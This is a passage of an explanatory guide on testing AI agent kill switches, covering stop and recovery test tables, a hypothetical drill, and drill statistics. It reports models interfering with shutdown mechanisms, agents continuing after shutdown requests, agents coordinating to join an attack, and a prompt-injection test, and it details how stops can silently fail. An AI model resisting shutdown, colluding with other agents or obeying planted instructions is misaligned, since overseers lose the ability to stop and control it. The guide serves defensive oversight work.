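The decision is harder when the AI is part of business software from an outside vendor. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the switch. Both can control it if each places a separate hold on the latch.

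### The cost of staying down too long

A long stop can also do harm. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. Staff may work around the stop with unapproved tools, and people who remember a needless week of downtime may hesitate to use the switch next time. Saul recommends working out before an incident what the operator can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

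Some stops also shut down more than necessary. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that operators who can't determine how far an incident has spread may suspend an entire system. The institute proposes making AI systems easier to observe and their individual parts easier to control.

In the running example, an operator that has traced the fault to one workload type can restore the others sooner. It should latch the affected type before clearing the fleet-wide latch, because otherwise an affected job could start between the two steps.

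A rough calculation can help operators decide whether to delay restoring service for more tests. If a day of downtime costs $20,000 and another day of tests would reduce the chance of a repeat from 10% to 4%, waiting is worthwhile if a repeat would cost more than about $333,000. These probabilities are guesses, so the calculation shouldn't override a failed test. It is most useful for showing when further tests would add little.

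The operator should also schedule regular reviews of the stop, such as every 24 hours. At each review, the operator can restore part of the service, continue the investigation or move the work to people or simpler software. If the cause is still unknown after several reviews, retiring the agent may be better than keeping its users waiting. In IT Brew's article on decommissioning, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix recommends deactivating an agent without deleting it and archiving its prompts, reference material and guardrails. The operator can then restore the agent if someone later finds the cause.

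## What should a kill switch be tested against?

An operator who has just re-armed the system knows that the stop works, but that knowledge goes out of date. A kill switch can break without anyone noticing because, unlike most controls, it isn't in constant use. Kelly, in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, compares it to a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

Kelly gives several examples of changes that can break a kill switch while ordinary runs still succeed. A service changes the way it renews tokens, and the command that revokes them starts returning an error that nobody reads. An upgrade to the agent framework changes how sub-agents register, so a stop no longer finds them. Or the operator moves its agents to a hosting service that treats a termination command as only a request.

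In a 2026 survey that Kelly cites, only 5% of security leaders were confident they could contain a compromised agent. Kelly thinks most of them have a kill switch but have never tested it from start to finish. That is plausible, but it is Kelly's interpretation, and Waxell, which published the article on its blog, sells a kill switch.

A kill switch that has worked before can also fail under conditions nobody has tested. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a kill switch for turning off faulty traffic rules. Staff had used it several times, and on December 5, 2025 they followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied the switch to a rule that runs another set of rules, and this caused a software error. Cloudflare's network failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). Surfing Complexity's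 *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still recommends kill switches, on the ground that every system eventually behaves in ways its builders didn't expect. The outage shows why an operator needs to record which conditions it has tested as well as how many stops have succeeded.

### Setting the pass criteria

The operator should write the pass criteria before the test, as Khan did for the framework tests. Otherwise, staff may accept a stop that took 25 seconds just because it eventually worked.

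The time limit should depend on how much harm the operator can accept. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, proposes that people must be able to stop an AI system within the time the mission requires. Suppose staff in the running example can correct up to 60 bad writes by hand. The fleet makes 6 writes a second, so it has to stop within 10 seconds of the trip.

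This is achievable if the launchers check the latch at every launch, the reaper sweeps every second and each container gets a 1-second grace period.

Other work allows more time to stop the agents. Eurasia Review reports that the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on July 28, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm. An hour would be far too long for agents that change customer records.

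### Stopping tests

The tests below use scripts instead of agents. Each script writes numbered rows to a test database, so staff can see which writes happened and when.

| Test | Set-up | Fault or action | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle system | No runs and an empty queue | Trip the switch, then submit a job | The control plane refuses the job, and no container starts in 10 minutes |
| Mid-run | 60 containers at work | Trip the switch | After 10 seconds, no container has a live process and no write arrives |
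| During launch | Four containers starting | Trip the switch | All four end within 10 seconds, and the store records no launch after the trip |
| Ignored SIGTERM | Ten running containers that ignore the signal | Trip the switch | All ten end within 2 seconds |
| Recreated containers | A controller that keeps 20 containers running | Trip the switch | No replacement is running after 10 seconds, and none appears in the next 10 minutes |
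| Unreachable host | 20 containers on one host | Cut its link to the control plane, then trip the switch | The switch reports 20 unconfirmed containers until staff verify that the power is off, within 5 minutes |
| Lost latch store | Jobs in the queue | Shut down the store, trip the switch, then restart the store | Nothing launches during the outage; the store shows "stopped" within 1 second of its return, and the reaper ends anything launched in that second |
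| Restart of the switch | 60 containers at work | Kill the reaper just after the trip, and restart the latch store | The latch and epoch are unchanged, and a new reaper finishes within 10 seconds of starting |
| Several agents | Six scripts that use one another's output | Let a faulty result spread, then stop the whole group | No write based on the faulty result arrives after 10 seconds |
| Delegated work | A helper on another server, a queued message and a mailing due in 5 minutes | Trip the switch | From 10 seconds after the trip, none of them causes an effect in the next 10 minutes |
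| Revoked credential | A copy of a database token on a separate machine | Trip the switch, then try the copy every second | The database refuses every attempt after 10 seconds |

The idle test is useful because any container that starts during it must have come from a schedule, an autoscaler or some other route around the latch. In a busy fleet, staff could easily mistake such a container for a late launch.

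A kill switch should also be tested at different points in a run. Joshi stops a harness before it sends a request to the model, during the reply, while an approval is pending, during a tool call and during a wait to retry, and repeats two of these tests 30 times to catch race conditions. The tests count requests by sequence number instead of by time, because a request sent just before the stop can have the same millisecond timestamp as the stop. An exit code isn't sufficient evidence that a stop worked. In the three trials in which a command kept running after the stop, Joshi's harness exited with code 0, which normally means success.

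Restarting the switch can restore outdated state. Zhu and Wang opened a second copy of their control software before a stop and had it attempt an action after the stop. The attempt failed because the software reloaded the stored state before deciding whether to proceed. Joshi describes a related fault, in which a crash marker survives a deliberate stop and the restarted software resumes the stopped work. The test should also include restarting the control plane while the latch is set.

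Testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together. According to Homeland Security News Wire, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A group test also has to give a fault time to spread. In the smart-home test by Zhan and colleagues, rejecting the faulty schedule at its source worked when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. There were no faulty lamp commands, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. The same method failed when the alert came late. An operator who tested only the early alert would have approved the method.

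The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the systems running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*. Staff should test each control with the others turned off. Otherwise, if the reaper kills every container in 2 seconds, for example, nobody will notice that the network block has failed.

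All the tests in the table start when the kill switch is tripped, so they would not have found the fault at OpenAI on September 20, when the alert worked but the automatic shutdown didn't. At least one test should start with forbidden behaviour, such as a script that tries to reach a blocked address, and continue through the alert until the last container has stopped.

### Recovery tests

A system that stops perfectly may still restart by itself, refuse to restart or lose work.

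| Test | Set-up | Fault or action | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised re-arm | The latch is set | Try to clear it with a trip credential, then with one approver instead of two | The store refuses and logs both attempts, and the latch holds |
| Re-arming alone | 25 old jobs in the queue and free places on the hosts | Two authorised people clear the latch | No container starts in 10 minutes |
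| Safe run | The latch is clear | Submit a job that adds two numbers | The sum is correct, and the database has exactly one new row |
| Second trip | Six safe runs at work | Trip the switch again | The runs end within 10 seconds, and the epoch rises by one |
| False alarm | 60 safe runs at work and 25 safe jobs waiting | Trip the switch, then restore service | All 85 jobs finish, and each job's number appears once |
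| Control | All monitors on | Complete one safe run without a trip | The result is correct, no alert arrives and the latch stays open |

The false-alarm test should kill some runs after the database has accepted their write but before they have received the reply, since these runs are the most likely to repeat the write when restarted. Work can also be lost, for instance if the control plane records a killed run as finished.

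Staff therefore have to check that each of the 85 numbers appears exactly once. Counting rows is not enough, because the database would still contain 85 rows if one job's result were missing and another's appeared twice.

The control test checks that ordinary work can finish. It is necessary because a completely broken system would pass many of the stopping tests. For example, if no job can start, no late container will appear. A monitor that trips the switch on every run would also do well on those tests.

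Staff should also check that the tests can detect a failure. They should turn off the reaper in an isolated system, repeat the mid-run test and confirm that it fails. Zhu and Wang ran a similar check by giving their separate checking program 44 altered records of their test runs, each containing a hidden error or rule violation. The program rejected all 44. This is good evidence that it detects those kinds of fault, although the researchers chose the faults themselves.

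### A complete stop drill

This hypothetical drill uses a replica of the running example, with scripts instead of agents and a test database instead of customer records. At the start, 60 containers are running, four are starting and 25 jobs are waiting. Four of the running containers ignore SIGTERM, and so does the last one to start.

One run has also started a helper on another server. The helper has a copy of the run's database token and writes a row every 10 seconds.

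The operator set the criteria the day before. The store must record no launches after the trip, and after 10 seconds there must be no live containers or writes. The recovery criteria are those in the table, except that staff wait 2 minutes instead of 10 after clearing the latch.

| Time | Event | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | A staff member trips the switch, and the epoch rises from 30 to 31 | Latch store's log | |
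| 10:00:00.3 | The reaper sends SIGTERM to the 60 running containers | Hosts' logs | |
| 10:00:00.5 | The issuer revokes the database tokens | Issuer's log | |
| 10:00:01.3 | SIGKILL ends the four running containers that ignored SIGTERM | Kernel flags on the hosts | |
| 10:00:08.3 | The last of the four late containers ends | Kernel flags on all three hosts | Pass |
| 10:00:10.0 | Staff find no launch after the trip | Launch records and hosts' logs | Pass |
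| 10:00:14.0 | The database accepts a row from the helper | Database's audit log | Fail |
| 10:00:24.0 | The database accepts another row from the helper | Database's audit log | Fail |
| 10:00:34.0 | The database refuses the helper's next write | Database's audit log | |
| 10:03 | Staff stop the helper | Process list on its server | |
| 10:05 | The store refuses attempts to clear the latch with a trip credential and with a single approver | Latch store's log | Pass |
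| 10:06 | Two authorised people clear the latch | Latch store's log | |
| 10:08 | The 25 old jobs are still waiting | Queue and hosts' logs | Pass |
| 10:09 | A safe run with a new token adds 17 and 25, and writes 42 once | Database's audit log | Pass |
| 10:12:00 | A staff member trips the switch during six safe runs, and the epoch rises to 32 | Latch store's log | |
| 10:12:01.3 | The last of the six ends | Kernel flags on the hosts | Pass |

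The drill fails because the helper wrote two rows after the 10-second limit. Checking only the containers would have shown a successful stop after 8.3 seconds.

This happened because the database stores the issuer's response about each token for 30 seconds. The database checked the token at 10:00:00.2, when the original run made its last write just before the revocation, so the helper's copy worked until 10:00:30.2.

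Storing the answer for only 5 seconds would fix this, but it would raise the load on the issuer from about 2 checks a second to 6. After the change, staff should repeat the whole drill, since the extra load could cause a problem elsewhere.

The scripts could not edit any of the evidence in the table. Staff should also compare the clocks before the drill. If the database's clock were 5 seconds slow, its log would give the helper's row from 10:00:14 a time of 10:00:09, which is inside the limit.

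### Published proposals and experiments

The "stand-down drill" proposed in Homeland Security News Wire checks that a team of agents told to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything.

Tsipursky describes a more detailed drill for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, with a supplier notification and an account update still pending. The agent's credential has a fixed expiry time, and any delegated task must have the same limits. The employee withdraws permission halfway through, well before the credential would expire, because a credential that stops working at its expiry time doesn't show that revocation works.

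In Tsipursky's second test, the agent summarises a document containing a hostile instruction, such as an order to forward records to an unfamiliar address. The test checks whether the agent stays within its permissions, not whether the switch works, though an operator could use the test to trigger an alert.

Eurasia Review's article adds the requirement that staff can continue essential work without the AI. In the running example, the operator could keep the latch set for an hour and see whether staff can process urgent refunds by hand. If they can't, they may hesitate to trip the switch in a real emergency.

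These proposals are opinion pieces and report no results. Official requirements are limited so far. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US House of Representatives, would not require routine drills. Gulf News reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work.

In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tries four small controls on a program that never stops on its own: an external stop flag, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a detector for repeated patterns. The idea came partly from an account of a four-agent system that ran for 11 days with normal health checks before someone noticed a $47,000 bill. Hemingway's program only simulates the cost, by calling a pretend paid tool about five times a second.

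In the first experiment, the program checks the flag before each step and stops after at most 50 steps, which take about 10 seconds. But the demonstration stores the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. Another process normally can't change that setting afterwards, so an operator couldn't use the flag to stop a run in progress.

The program also continues if the flag is missing, so it would fail the lost-latch-store test, even though Hemingway recommends that controls fail closed. Hemingway presents the code as an example, written partly with AI, and recommends an external store for real use.

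Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to a self-built harness. Eleven items held, 14 failed, including the one on stopping, and five weren't tested. This is a self-assessment of one harness, but it is more informative than a claim that a product has a stop button, because each item names a testable condition.

Other experiments test whether the model obeys a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts one into recordings of earlier agent runs. The agent can check that the request is genuine, then either stops or continues its task. The study covers seven models and also examines their stated reasons for continuing and how easily they could recognise the test.

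Kelly cites a larger study by Palisade Research, with more than 100,000 trials of 13 models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of trials under some conditions, even after being told not to. The models differed greatly, so the 97% figure doesn't apply to agents in general, but the results do mean that a drill shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Scripts that ignore every request to stop are a good substitute for an uncooperative agent, and they can't recognise a test and behave better during it. However, they can only do what their author thought of.

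### What repeated drills prove

One successful drill shows that the switch can work. To estimate how often it fails, the operator has to repeat the drill. If the switch fails with probability p, and the drills are independent, the chance that all n drills succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
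```

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the switch's failure rate were above 22%, a run of 12 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The 22% is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. For large numbers of drills, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same bound.

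One failure in 12 drills raises the bound to about 34%. If staff repair the fault, they should start a new count, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

Repeating a drill is particularly useful for finding races. If a race makes one stop in ten fail, 12 drills have a 28% chance of missing it, and Joshi's 30 repetitions have a 4% chance. If each drill takes 12 minutes, an automated replica can run 300 of them in 60 hours.

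The same arithmetic applies to the control test. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one run in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm. At 30 launches a minute, that takes 100 minutes.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested in the drills. Suppose the operator runs 300 successful drills with every host reachable, but one real emergency in ten involves an unreachable host, and the switch always fails in that case. The failure rate in emergencies is then at least 10%, although the bound from the drills is 1%. More drills of the same kind would lower the bound without revealing the fault.

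The operator could run 20 of the 300 drills under each of 15 conditions. If all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for any single condition is about 14%. These bounds are weaker than a 1% bound for the easiest condition alone, but they are usually more useful.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If staff run 300 drills in a weekend on one version of the software, they will miss a configuration error that appears the following week. Twelve monthly drills cover more changes to the system but are too few to show that failures are rare, so an operator needs both the large batch and the monthly drills.

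### Testing in production or in a replica

A replica is the right place for destructive tests because staff can power off hosts, destroy the latch store and let scripts ignore every signal without harming customers. They can also repeat a drill hundreds of times.

A replica may differ from the live system in the detail that makes the kill switch fail. It may have newer credentials or fewer hosts, or lack a container that an engineer once started by hand. Only a test in production shows that the reaper has permission to kill the containers that are actually running.

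But a production drill disrupts real work. In the running example, stopping the whole fleet ends 60 runs, and a 12-minute drill delays about 360 launches. The drill may also cause the kind of failure it was meant to prevent, since Cloudflare's outage began with a routine use of its switch. Staff should therefore try each new condition in the replica first.

A smaller production test avoids most of the disruption. The operator can keep one safe run on each host, label these three runs as a separate workload type and trip only that type's latch several times a day. This tests the real hosts, credentials and network. It doesn't test the fleet-wide latch or whether the reaper can handle 60 containers at once, so the operator still needs an occasional full stop, preferably when there is little work.

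Kelly recommends choosing stop mechanisms that are also used in normal operation. An operator could follow this advice by using the kill switch for maintenance shutdowns instead of a separate procedure. Each shutdown would then test the latch, the reaper and the restart on the live system with almost no extra work. But the agents are normally cooperative during maintenance, so these shutdowns can't replace the harder tests.

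The US guidance of October 2026 recommends that people and AI systems attack the controls before an operator deploys them. According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance limits AI attackers to cases where actions outside their task could not harm critical systems. This limit is a strong reason to run such tests in an isolated replica.

### How often to repeat the tests

Kelly suggests testing before release and then on a schedule. No published evidence establishes the best interval, but a simple estimate can help in choosing one. Suppose changes silently break the switch twice a year, at random times, and the next drill always finds the fault.

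| Interval between drills | Average time before a drill finds the fault | Share of the year with a broken switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 days | 25% |
| 1 month | 15 days | 8% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 2% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.3% |

Daily drills add little over weekly ones if the tests need staff, but an automated test on three safe runs uses very few resources. A reasonable schedule for the running example would be to run the small production test every day, all the stopping and recovery tests in the replica every week, and a full production stop every three months.

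The operator should repeat the relevant tests after any change to credentials, the agent framework, the hosting or the switch. If a test fails, staff should reverse the change or keep the affected agents stopped until they fix the fault.

Automated tests can also stop working over time. Joshi's harness can run in more than one mode, and a comparison found that 32 stored test results and six test files for one mode were failing unnoticed because the default tests still passed. Someone should receive an alert when a scheduled drill fails or doesn't run.

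Automated drills don't test the people who have to decide whether to trip the switch. In the earlier estimate of exposure, that decision took 600 of the 755 seconds. A few times a year, the operator should send the on-call staff a realistic alert without warning, including at night, and measure how long they take to trip the switch. They should trip it in the replica or on the safe runs, so that the test doesn't interrupt customers' work.
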